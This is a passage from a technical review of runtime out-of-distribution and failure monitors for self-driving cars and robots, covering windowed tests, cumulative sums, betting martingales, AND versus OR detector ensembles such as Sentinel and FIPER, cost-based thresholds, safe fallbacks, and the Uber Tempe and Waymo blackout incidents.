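Kaur and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate for a window stays below the target, but their proof assumes that the 20 p-values are independent. The p-values all come from the same window, and Fisher's method is sensitive to such dependence. If all 20 were identical, the method would flag about 25% of familiar windows at a 5% target. In a test with five p-values, the average false-alarm rate matched the target, but the test used about 862 overlapping calibration windows from 34 drives instead of one per drive.

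The guarantee also applies only to a single window, rather than to a whole drive. Kaur and colleagues point out that a guarantee for a sequence would need a new calibration set for every window, which is impractical. If the car checked ten windows a second, a 5% false alarm rate would mean 1,800 flagged windows an hour.

In simulated drives with gradually worsening conditions, CODiT had an AUROC of 0.997 for fog, 0.967 for snow and 0.989 for darkness. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the first alarm came on average 0 to 1.4 windows after the first unfamiliar window. The delay would probably be longer at a false-alarm rate low enough for a real drive.

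Longer windows do not help much if the score is weak. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a 3D object detector. Extending the monitor's window from one image to eight reduced the false-alarm rate at 95% detection only from 82.6% to 77.4%.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It adds up evidence of novelty and subtracts a small allowance δ at each step:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − δ)

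Here eₜ is the evidence from the current image, and the detector raises an alarm when the sum Sₜ exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose δ is 1 and τ is 4. One image with evidence of 3 raises the sum from zero to 2, and two images with no evidence bring it back to zero. If the evidence stays at 3, the sum goes to 2, 4 and 6, and the detector raises an alarm at the third image. Stronger evidence shortens the delay, but a change that adds less than δ per image may never cause an alarm.

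The formula alone does not guarantee a limit on false alarms. If engineers make further assumptions about the evidence, they can calculate a minimum average time between false alarms, as *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos with Asymptotic Bounds* (2020) does for security cameras. Otherwise, they have to set τ by testing the detector on whole familiar drives, as in run-level calibration.

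### A running bet against familiarity

A martingale is a bet that is fair as long as the data are familiar. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on every image that its p-value will be small. After each image, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

0.5 / √p

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values for familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is exactly 1, so the gambler makes no money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 100 units is then at most 1%. This is also the maximum probability of a false alarm over the whole drive, however long it lasts, for a detector that raises an alarm at 100 units.

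If the drive begins with unfamiliar images whose p-values are all 0.01, the gambler's money grows to 5, 25 and then 125 units, and the alarm comes at the third image. But during familiar driving, a fair bet usually loses money slowly. After a minute of it, the gambler typically has so little left that it takes about 75 of the same unfamiliar images to reach 100 units. That is a delay of 7.5 seconds, or about 100 metres at 50 km/h.

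Engineers can prevent this by topping the money up to one unit whenever it falls below that, which turns the bet into a cumulative sum of logarithms. The guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms instead of limiting them over the whole drive. With an alarm threshold of c units, the detector checks at least c familiar images on average before a false alarm. For one false alarm per hundred hours, c is 3.6 million, and ten consecutive images with a p-value of 0.01 are enough to reach it. The alarm comes 0.9 seconds after the first of them, when the vehicle has travelled another 12.5 metres.

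Both guarantees require that earlier images do not help to predict the next p-value, but on a real drive they do. A familiar road sign that keeps the p-value at 0.01 for ten images would cause a false alarm even at the threshold of 3.6 million. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that martingale methods do not apply directly to correlated camera images. They use the betting formula as a score and choose the alarm threshold by experiment, so their detectors have no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

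### The Vanderbilt tests

Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors. The first uses an autoencoder that produces several slightly different reconstructions of each image. The detector calculates a p-value for each reconstruction, combines the p-values with the betting formula, and adds up the results over time with a CUSUM. The second uses a network trained to map familiar images close to one central point. An image's novelty score is its distance from that point, and the detector applies the betting formula to a sliding window of 10 to 20 images.

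In the emergency-braking test, a simulated car approached a stopped car from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h, with 20 images a second. The networks had trained on light rain, up to 20 on a scale of 100. Rain increased gradually in all 200 test episodes, passing 20 in 92 of them and staying within the training range in the other 108. With one group of settings, the detectors raised false alarms in zero to two of the 108 episodes and missed none of the 92. With settings chosen to give no false alarms, they missed zero to two of the 92.

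The average delay was 12 to 24 images, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. In that time the car would travel 8 to 17 metres at 50 km/h, and about twice as far at its starting speed. Some of this delay is harmless, because rain just above 20 hardly affects the car's estimate of distance. But in one episode shown in the paper, the error in that estimate grew to almost nine metres and the car, which did not act on the alarm, hit the obstacle.

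Zero false alarms in 108 episodes is limited evidence of a low false alarm rate, because the episodes may have been short. One familiar episode shown in the paper lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 episodes contain about 13 minutes of driving, and the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 false alarms an hour. The researchers also appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same 200 episodes. The autoencoder with 20 reconstructions took 65 milliseconds per image, so it could not have kept up with images arriving every 50 milliseconds on the computer they used. The second detector took less than three milliseconds.

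In the self-driving test, lines painted on the road misled a simulated car that steered by camera. The detectors recognised the attack in all 105 episodes, 69 of which ended in a crash, but the paper doesn't report how many false alarms occurred in this test.

The third test used real recordings from Ford cars, at seven images a second. The familiar data came from cloudy motorway driving and the unfamiliar data from sunny residential streets. There were no false alarms in 50 familiar episodes of 20 seconds, about 17 minutes in total, and at most one missed detection in 50 unfamiliar episodes. The average detection delay was 10 to 16 images, or 1.4 to 2.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h would travel 20 to 32 metres.

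An earlier version of the autoencoder detector did much worse in Kaur and colleagues' simulated drives. Its AUROC was 0.52 for fog, 0.53 for snow and 0.51 for darkness, all close to chance. Adding up evidence over time therefore did not help when the underlying score barely changed under the shift.

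## Alarm on any detector or only when all agree: tests on robots

Sentinel and FIPER, two monitors for robot policies, each combine two detectors. Sentinel raises an alarm when either detector does, and FIPER only when both do at the same time. The policies they monitor can generate many different plans from the same camera image, and the robot carries out one of them.

### How Sentinel works

Agia, Sinha and colleagues built Sentinel to detect two kinds of failure (*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, 2024). In an erratic failure, the robot's plans keep changing, for example between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In a task-progression failure, the plans are steady but wrong, as when the robot puts an object in the wrong place.

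The first member, STAC, looks for erratic plans. In one task, the robot plans 16 steps, carries out four and then plans again. The last 12 steps of the old plan and the first 12 of the new one cover the same moments. Two single plans might differ by chance, so STAC samples 256 plans each time and measures the statistical distance D between the two sets. Its score is the running total:

Sₜ = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

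The distances are never negative, so the total is highest at the end of a run. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. The 5% false-alarm target therefore covers a whole run, although ten runs are too few to guarantee it. They also excluded successful runs with jerky or otherwise unacceptable movements from the calibration data, so the target applies only to successful runs without such movements.

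A running total also grows with the length of the run, and failed runs tend to last longest. Römer and colleagues, who developed FIPER, found that accumulated scores detected failures late, and mostly because failed runs were longer.

The second member is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. It receives a video of the run at about one image a second, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The researchers prompted it to write questions about the robot's movements, answer them, assess the progress and conclude with "ok" or "failure". They queried it twice per run and did not calibrate it on successful runs. GPT-4o, one of the models they used, took 14 seconds on average to answer, longer than the 13-second limit of one simulated task.

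Agia and colleagues chose the any-member rule because they expected each detector to catch failures the other would miss. They had no failure data for setting weights, so they treated both kinds of failure as equally important. The rule also lets STAC raise an alarm without waiting for the slower vision-language model. They acknowledge that the detectors' false alarms can add up. Their formal bound covers STAC alone, because nothing limits the vision-language model's false-alarm rate.

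### What Sentinel gained over its members

Each cell gives the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successful runs left alone:

| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mainly erratic failures | 99% / 94% | 77% / 91% | 100% / 87% |
| Closing a box, mainly task-progression failures | 65% / 97% | 88% / 89% | 96% / 86% |
| Covering an object | 12% / 93% | 85% / 93% | 88% / 89% |
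| Pushing a real chair | 80% / 90% | 90% / 100% | 100% / 90% |

According to the paper's abstract, Sentinel detects 18% more failures than either member alone, but in these four tests the gain over the better member was only 1 to 10 percentage points. For erratic failures, the combination detected one percentage point more of the failures than STAC alone but raised the false alarm rate from 6% to 13%. The stronger argument for Sentinel is that an engineer may not know which kind of failure to expect. In the covering task, for example, STAC alone would have missed 88% of the failures.

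In the chair test, a mobile robot with one arm had to push a chair under a table, and it failed when the chair turned aside. The test had 10 successful and 10 failed runs. STAC caught eight of the failures, the vision-language model nine and Sentinel all ten. STAC also raised a false alarm in one successful run, so Sentinel did too. With so few runs, Sentinel's true detection rate could be anywhere above 69% and its false-alarm rate anywhere between 0.3% and 45%, at 95% confidence.

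By the same counts, STAC caught eight failures, the model caught nine and together they caught ten, so seven must have been caught by both. The all-member rule would therefore have caught at most 70% of the failures, with no false alarms. By the same calculation, it would have caught at most 57% of the task-progression failures in the box test and at most 9% of the failures in the covering task. At these thresholds, the any-member rule was clearly the better choice for Sentinel's members.

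### How FIPER works

FIPER's first detector measures novelty with random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy another on familiar data. Römer and colleagues apply it to the features that the robot's policy computes from camera images, so the score can ignore visual details that the policy ignores. They trained this detector on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, then calibrated the thresholds on the same runs. This reuse can make the thresholds too low and cause extra false alarms. They say that their formal bound strictly requires separate runs, but that reusing them worked well in practice.

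The second member, action-chunk entropy, measures how uncertain the policy is about its next movements. It samples between 30 and 256 plans, depending on the task. For each future step, it divides the space around the planned gripper positions into cells and calculates the entropy of the plans' distribution across them. The score is the sum of these entropies over all steps.

Entropy can separate a choice between two good routes from real uncertainty, which variance cannot always do. If half the plans put the gripper 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half put it 10 cm to the right, the variance is 100 cm², but the entropy is only 1 bit because the plans occupy just two cells. A more worrying case is when the plans are spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, each 2 cm wide. The variance then falls to about 21 cm², but the entropy rises to 3 bits.

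FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a sliding window and raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same step. Römer and colleagues chose this rule because a policy can often handle unfamiliar images, and its plans can briefly become uncertain even in successful runs. They expected unfamiliar images and uncertain plans to occur together in real failures.

The tests of FIPER covered five tasks. In simulation, robots sorted blocks into boxes, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into position. In the real world, one robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape and another pushed a chair. The chair data had been published with Sentinel. The test runs included changes meant to cause failures, such as different block sizes, a rotated rope or a different starting position for the chair.

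### FIPER's comparison of the two rules

Römer and colleagues compared the two rules using three kinds of threshold: a constant threshold, a band that works as in FAIL-Detect, and a time-varying threshold. The first two are designed to limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole successful run under familiar conditions. The time-varying threshold treats each step separately, so it is more sensitive but does not limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

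These are the averages over the five tasks. The last column gives the average time of the first alarm in detected failures, as a share of the maximum run length.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-member (AND) | Band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| All-member (AND) | Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| All-member (AND) | Time-varying | 91% | 65% | 30% |
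| Any-member (OR) | Band | 98% | 18% | 8% |
| Any-member (OR) | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Any-member (OR) | Time-varying | 100% | 5% | 2% |

With time-varying thresholds, AND looks far better than OR, which raised an alarm in almost every run. But this compares the rules at very different false-alarm rates, 35% for AND and 95% for OR. At the same thresholds, AND can never raise more false alarms than OR or catch more failures, so part of the difference follows from the rules themselves. An engineer who wanted to use OR would choose stricter thresholds, and Römer and colleagues recommend the constant threshold for that rule.

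AND with time-varying thresholds and OR with constant thresholds had the closest detection rates. AND caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm on 65% of successes, while OR caught 93% and raised no alarm on 43%. This comparison is better evidence for AND, which raised many fewer false alarms at nearly the same detection rate. However, OR raised its alarms earlier, and its figure for successes had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across repetitions.

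The choice of settings may also have affected the result. For the main comparison with other detectors, Römer and colleagues tried window lengths from 1 to 50 steps and all three thresholds, then kept the settings that performed best on the test runs, by a measure that gave extra credit for early alarms. For FIPER, they chose windows of 25 and 50 steps. No run in the chair task lasted longer than 22 steps, so the window there covered the whole run and worked as a running total, like STAC's. An engineer would have to choose the settings before seeing the test results, and would probably get a somewhat worse monitor.

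The formal bound on false alarms is of little use in interpreting these results. It does not apply to the time-varying threshold, which FIPER uses for its best results. It also covers only successful runs under familiar conditions, and the researchers deliberately altered many of the test runs. Judging by the success rates, about two thirds of the successful runs in sorting and stacking were altered, as were about two fifths in the T-pushing task and all of those on the real robots. With constant thresholds and false-alarm targets that averaged 5.5%, AND raised false alarms on 13% of successful runs. This does not contradict the bound, because the bound does not cover the altered runs.

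### How much the second member helped FIPER

Comparing FIPER with its own entropy member is more informative, because their detection rates are almost equal. Both use time-varying thresholds. Each cell again gives failures caught and successes left alone:

| Task | Test runs | Entropy alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 76% / 54% | 75% / 57% |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 84% / 61% | 84% / 62% |
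| Pushing a T-shaped object | 300 | 99% / 43% | 98% / 44% |
| Folding a pretzel | 20 | 100% / 64% | 100% / 70% |
| Pushing a chair | 20 | 100% / 60% | 100% / 93% |
| Average | | 92% / 56% | 92% / 65% |

On average, also requiring novelty before raising an alarm cut false alarms on successful runs by 9 percentage points without missing more failures. But most of that reduction comes from the chair task, where 33 points correspond to only three or four runs. In the three simulated tasks, which account for 1,500 of the 1,540 test runs, the reduction was 1 to 3 points.

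The novelty detector probably added so little in simulation because it flagged too many runs. With time-varying thresholds, OR flagged 95% of successful runs, while entropy alone flagged about 44%. The novelty detector must therefore have flagged about half of all successful runs without entropy also flagging them. A detector that flags most runs removes few false alarms under AND and adds many under OR.

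On the chair task, FIPER caught 100% of failures and raised no alarm on 93% of successes, close to Sentinel's 100% and 90%. This does not show that AND and OR work equally well, because the two monitors combine different detectors. The test sets may also differ, since Römer and colleagues report a 67% success rate for this task, while Sentinel's test had equal numbers of successes and failures.

### Runs in which only one member raises an alarm

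At fixed thresholds, AND and OR differ only in runs where one member raises an alarm alone, or where both do but at different times. OR counts these runs as alarms, and AND does not. If they are more common among failures than among successes, OR has the higher balanced accuracy. If they are more common among successes, AND does. The published figures allow this check for both monitors, assuming that FIPER's two rules used the same windows:

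| Monitor and test | Failures with a lone alarm | Successes with a lone alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, pushing a chair | 30% | 10% |
| Sentinel, closing a box (task-progression) | 39% | 14% |
| Sentinel, covering an object | 79% | 8% |
| FIPER, constant threshold | 34% | 44% |
| FIPER, band | 26% | 66% |
| FIPER, time-varying threshold | 9% | 60% |

For Sentinel, an alarm from only one detector was good evidence of failure, because each detector caught failures that the other missed and seldom raised false alarms. For FIPER, such an alarm was more common in successful runs than in failed ones at all three thresholds. The two results are therefore consistent, and each rule suited its own detectors at the thresholds tested.

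The table also weakens Römer and colleagues' claim that most failures combine unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions. They base this on AND catching 91% of failures, but the novelty detector flagged most runs anyway. With the stricter constant thresholds, the two detectors raised an alarm together in only 59% of failures.

### A fair comparison

To settle which rule is better for a given pair of members, researchers would have to compare them at the same false-alarm rate. They could first convert both scores to a common scale, giving values aₜ and bₜ at each step t. For each run, they would then record one number for each rule:

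- Any-member: the highest value over the run of max(aₜ, bₜ)
- All-member: the highest value over the run of min(aₜ, bₜ)

The conformal formula would give one threshold for each of these numbers at a chosen false-alarm target, such as 10% per successful run. The thresholds would be stricter for OR and looser for AND. The researchers could then compare how many failures each rule caught and how early.

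They would also need separate runs for training the members, choosing the windows, calibrating and testing. The false-alarm rate on altered successes should be reported separately, because rates that are equal under familiar conditions may differ greatly after a benign shift. The test also needs enough failures to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the true rate is 90%, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points with 10 failures and 3 with 100.

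The earlier example of two independent Gaussian scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, shows what such a test might find. Both rules again have a false-alarm rate of 5% under familiar conditions. These are the shares of runs flagged after different changes:

| Change | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Failure that raises both scores by 2 | 80% | 77% |
| Failure that raises one score by 3 | 22% | 86% |
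| Benign shift that raises one score by 2 | 20% | 53% |

AND is only slightly better at catching failures that raise both scores. Its main advantage is that it ignores most benign shifts that affect a single score, such as a new background that the policy handles with confidence. For the same reason, it misses most failures that affect only one score.

### Tests on vision-language-action policies

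Sentinel and FIPER each monitored policies trained for a single task. Vision-language-action policies such as OpenVLA follow written instructions and handle many tasks, which makes familiar behaviour harder to define. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested several detectors on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks. The policy succeeded in 51% of runs. They measured balanced accuracy separately on tasks that the detectors had been developed on (seen) and tasks held back from them (unseen), with 0.5 as chance:

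| Novelty score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| logpZO | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Distance to the nearest cluster | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Random network distillation | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Most of these scores were close to chance on unseen tasks, perhaps because a new task looks unfamiliar whether or not the robot succeeds. The action-based scores were not clearly better. On seen tasks, STAC reached 0.67 and action-chunk entropy 0.61.

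These tests cover single scores and do not compare AND with OR, but they suggest that neither rule would help much with some of these scores. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 20% of successes, and is then combined with one that flags half of all runs at random. AND catches 40% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes, while OR catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 60% of successes. Balanced accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.65 under both rules.

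Park and colleagues propose a detector that, unlike Sentinel and FIPER, requires examples of failed runs as well as successful ones. Each run needs a label only for its outcome, not for the moment when something went wrong. In training, the highest score in a failed run has to exceed the highest in a successful one. They report that the detector was 13.1% more accurate than a vision-language monitor and over 2,000 times as fast.

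### Which members suit each rule

The any-member rule needs members that each have a low false-alarm rate, because one bad member can make the whole monitor unusable. When Sentinel's vision-language model was GPT-4o, it raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs of the covering task, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in all of them. Adding either to STAC would therefore have produced false alarms in at least 95% of successful runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false-alarm rate was 16%, or 7% with a majority vote over three prompts. In the box tests, GPT-4o was the best of the three, and Claude raised false alarms in about two thirds of successful runs.

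Agia and colleagues used the model that did best in each task. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) says his monitoring methods require no failure data or task-specific supervision. This is true of STAC's calibration, but an engineer would need some labelled runs from the task to choose among these models. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

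Requiring all detectors to agree works only if each one catches most failures. STAC caught only 12% of failures in the covering task, so at that threshold no combination that required its agreement could have caught more than 12%. The rule works best when the detectors' false alarms have different causes, for example when one is triggered by unfamiliar images and the other by a choice between two good routes.

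If engineers have even a few dozen failed runs, they can count how often each detector is the only one to raise an alarm, in failed runs and in successful ones. Without such runs, they have to judge from what the detectors measure. An action-consistency check and a progress check detect different failures, which favours OR. A novelty score that also responds to harmless changes is better suited to AND, where it can't trigger an alarm unless a second detector agrees. The consequences of each kind of error can still change the choice. Römer and colleagues suggest OR for FIPER when a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

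## What false alarms and missed detections cost

A robot loses time when it stops for a false alarm, but it may injure someone when it misses a danger. If engineers can estimate how serious each error is and how often unfamiliar inputs arrive, they can calculate the best alarm threshold. They can use the same calculation to decide whether one detector should be enough to raise an alarm or two should have to agree.

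### The cheapest threshold

Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, c_F the cost of a false alarm, and c_M the extra cost of missing an OOD input compared with raising an alarm on it.

When a new input gets the score s, the expected cost of an alarm is c_F times the probability that the input is familiar. The expected cost of silence is c_M times the probability that it is OOD. An alarm is therefore cheaper when:

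P(OOD | s) × c_M > P(ID | s) × c_F

Bayes' rule turns this into:

p(s | OOD) / p(s | ID) > ((1 − π) / π) × (c_F / c_M)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often OOD and familiar inputs produce the score s. The right side is the odds that an input is familiar, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

If one input in 10,000 is out-of-distribution (OOD) and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the robot should raise an alarm only when the score is at least ten times as likely for an OOD input as for a familiar one. If the two errors are equally harmful, the score must be about 10,000 times as likely.

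Engineers can rarely apply the rule directly, because a calibration set of familiar inputs provides only p(s | ID). But every threshold implies a cost ratio, and engineers can check whether that ratio is reasonable.

### When fewer than 1% of alarms are real

Suppose a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and flags 1% of familiar ones. If 100 of a million inputs are OOD and the other 999,900 are familiar, the detector raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are correct.

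With 111 false alarms for each real one, the detector is still better than none if a miss does more than 111 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a delivery robot pauses for two seconds after each alarm, 111 needless pauses take less than four minutes, which is worth it to avoid a collision. If a person has to spend two minutes on each alarm, the false alarms take up 3.7 hours of work for every real one.

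Not every missed OOD input causes an accident. If one in 1,000 does, c_M includes only a thousandth of the cost of an accident.

A detector can be worth having even if its threshold is not the best one. The next table assumes Gaussian scores with the same spread for familiar and OOD inputs. It gives the total cost per million inputs, measured in false alarms:

| Cost of one miss | No detector | 1% false-alarm rate | Best threshold | False-alarm and detection rates at the best threshold |
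|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 10,500 | 2,400 | 0.05% and 63% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 12,500 | 0.42% and 83% |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 60,000 | 49,700 | 2.3% and 95% |

If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the 1% threshold is worse than having no detector, but a stricter threshold halves the total harm from misses and false alarms. The 1% threshold is the best choice only if a miss is as bad as about 1,500 false alarms.

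The cost rule also applies to combinations. Suppose the robot has two independent detectors, each with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. When both flag an input, the likelihood ratio is 90 × 90 = 8,100, and about 45% of such alarms are real. When only one flags it, the ratio is 90 × (0.10 / 0.99), or about 9.1. Acting on a single detector's alarm is then worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 9,999 / 9.1, or about 1,100, times as much as a false alarm. The any-member rule has a lower expected cost than the all-member rule only above that threshold.

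### The hazards of the fallback

How much harm an alarm does depends on what the robot does next. Braking to a stop is usually harmless in an empty warehouse, but in traffic the car behind may not stop in time. A drone that lands immediately may come down on a road. A remote operator can make a better decision than either machine, but takes time to answer. The best alarm threshold can therefore change during a journey, even if the detector and the inputs stay the same.

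A fallback that sounds sensible can also be dangerous. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone told to land in a parking lot, where it could hit people. The paper's system, FORTRESS, looks for safer places before any alarm, because large vision-language models can take several seconds to answer.

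During normal operation, FORTRESS uses such a model to mark possible landing or parking places in the camera image and stores their coordinates. A language model also lists general dangers, such as being near a human. FORTRESS then compares descriptions of the surroundings with these dangers, using thresholds calibrated on descriptions from safe operation. After an alarm, it plans a path around the dangerous areas to one of the stored places. FORTRESS can distinguish a ladder, which is safe to pass, from a ladder with a person on it.

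The best version of FORTRESS separated safe from unsafe descriptions with 90% balanced accuracy on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. Asking a language model directly reached 87% at best. However, FORTRESS dropped to 73% and 66% with two other models for comparing descriptions, so its advantage depends on which comparison model it uses.

### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

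A fallback can also become impossible before the alarm comes. A drone halfway across a busy road, for example, may have nowhere safe to land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this with model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

The controller always makes two plans. One is for completing the task, and the other leads to a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without its vision network. For a drone, this could be standing on the ground away from the road. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if an alarm comes after that action, the robot can still follow the rest of the second plan. That plan uses only measurements that remain reliable when vision fails, such as speed.

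The engineer also chooses the largest vision error that the controller must tolerate. A higher limit makes the robot more cautious in normal operation, while a lower one makes it use the fallback more often. The safety proof requires the alarm to go off by the time the error first exceeds this limit.

To set the alarm threshold, the researchers record runs in which they know the true error. They take the novelty score at the first excessive error in each run, and place the threshold near the low end of these scores. This adapts Luo and colleagues' method for limiting missed detections:

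missed-detection rate ≤ δ + 1 / (m + 1)

Here m is the number of recorded runs with an excessive error, and δ is the risk the engineer chooses. The bound gets worse if operating conditions differ from those in the recordings.

Sinha and colleagues first tested the controller on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. When the drone had to cross a road, it kept a landing area on the near side within reach, slowed down, and switched to one on the far side once it found a feasible path across. With a controller that looked for a fallback only after vision failed, the drone had to land on the road.

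A second simulation included the monitor's errors. An aircraft taxied along a runway using a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then encountered darkness, rain or snow. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900.

The missed-detection rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero even with a 5% bound. With a 10% bound, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that ended in the fallback would otherwise have failed.

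Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary for the task, even though hardly any were false alarms about the vision error. The test also did not account for the possibility that an aircraft stopped on a runway could block others. The controller cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, which makes each false alarm more disruptive.

### Late alarms on a Duckietown robot

An alarm that comes too late does as much harm as a missed detection. Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* with a Duckiebot, a small wheeled teaching robot from Duckietown. An autoencoder-based detector compared camera images with images of a clear lane, and an alarm stopped the motors. The experiment tested the detector and the motor stop, but the robot steered with conventional image processing, so there was no learned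 model for them to protect.

The researchers ran 40 tests with an obstacle 70 cm ahead of the robot, using four kinds of obstacle. The robot stopped in time in 35 runs and hit the obstacle in five. The median stopping distance was 14.5 cm.

In all 40 runs, the camera took at least one image with a score above the threshold before the robot reached the obstacle. In the five collisions, the detector finished its calculation too late. A check typically took about half a second, but the last two checks before each collision each took 0.62 to 1.33 seconds. Running several detectors in sequence on such a small computer would increase the delay.

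Yuhas and colleagues then used the recorded scores to simulate other thresholds. A lower threshold made the robot stop further from the obstacle and reduced the projected number of collisions. At a threshold of zero, there would be no collisions because the robot would never move. But lowering the threshold also made the robot stop more often while the obstacle was still too far away to be dangerous.

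Even the threshold in the real test was low enough that about 20% of clear-lane images would exceed it. The detector made about seven checks per run. If it made seven independent checks on a clear lane, the robot would avoid a false alarm only 21% of the time.

*Demo Abstract* (2022) describes a later Duckiebot with a faster computer and software designed to meet deadlines. The robot stopped when the researchers dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. Without confetti, it reached the end of the track with no false alarms. The detector responded in under 800 milliseconds. But the robot's object-recognition network became much slower when it shared the processor with the other programs, so running a detector can slow a robot's other software even when it raises no alarm.

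### Learning the threshold from human labels

Engineers who lack examples of OOD inputs can collect them during operation. Vishwakarma and colleagues, whose method limits missed detections, ask a person to label some inputs and adjust the threshold as follows:

1. The system starts with a threshold so low that it flags every input, and the person labels each one as familiar or OOD.
2. For each possible threshold, the system estimates the share of OOD inputs that it would miss and adds a safety margin for the limited number of labels.
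3. It uses the highest threshold for which the estimate plus the margin is within the limit, such as 5%.
4. The person continues to label every flagged input and a random sample of the others.

The person checks a random sample of the unflagged inputs because otherwise no one would find the OOD inputs the system missed. If the sample is 10% of the unflagged inputs, each OOD input in it counts as ten. The safety margin shrinks as more OOD labels arrive, so the system can gradually raise its threshold and send fewer familiar inputs to the person.

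The method needs many labels if OOD inputs are rare. With 100 possible thresholds, 90% confidence and a 5% limit, its formula requires about 15,000 OOD examples before the threshold can rise at all. If one input in 10,000 is OOD, the person would have to label about 150 million inputs first. The researchers' synthetic test needed far fewer labels because 20% of its inputs were OOD.

The method suits medical scans, the paper's main example, better than driving. A doctor can usually label a scan before anyone has to act on it, but a car often has to act before anyone can label the input. The guarantee also assumes that the kinds of OOD input stay the same.

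### Braking suppressed in Tempe

Two incidents on public roads show the consequences that false alarms and missed detections can have. Neither tested an ensemble of OOD detectors, so they are evidence about fallbacks, not about how to combine scores.

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

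| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking. |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends. The car sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually. |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel. |

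Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the earlier positions it had recorded and so failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. When it finally detected the emergency, it waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second, and the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

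Uber told the investigators that it had introduced this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The delay reduced the harm from false alarms but also postponed every correct alarm.

When the delay began, it was already too late for the car to avoid the pedestrian within the braking limits Uber had set, so the delay alone did not cause the collision. The software was also not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Uber changed this design after the crash.

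Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests. The NTSB (2019) concluded in draft testimony to the US Senate that this removed a layer of safety redundancy, because Uber had not fully replaced those systems.

### Robotaxis waiting for confirmation in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

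Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. to say that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, people at a public hearing later heard that there had been almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. Workers had to remove about 60 cars by hand. These figures are second-hand, but they fit Waymo's own description of the backlog.

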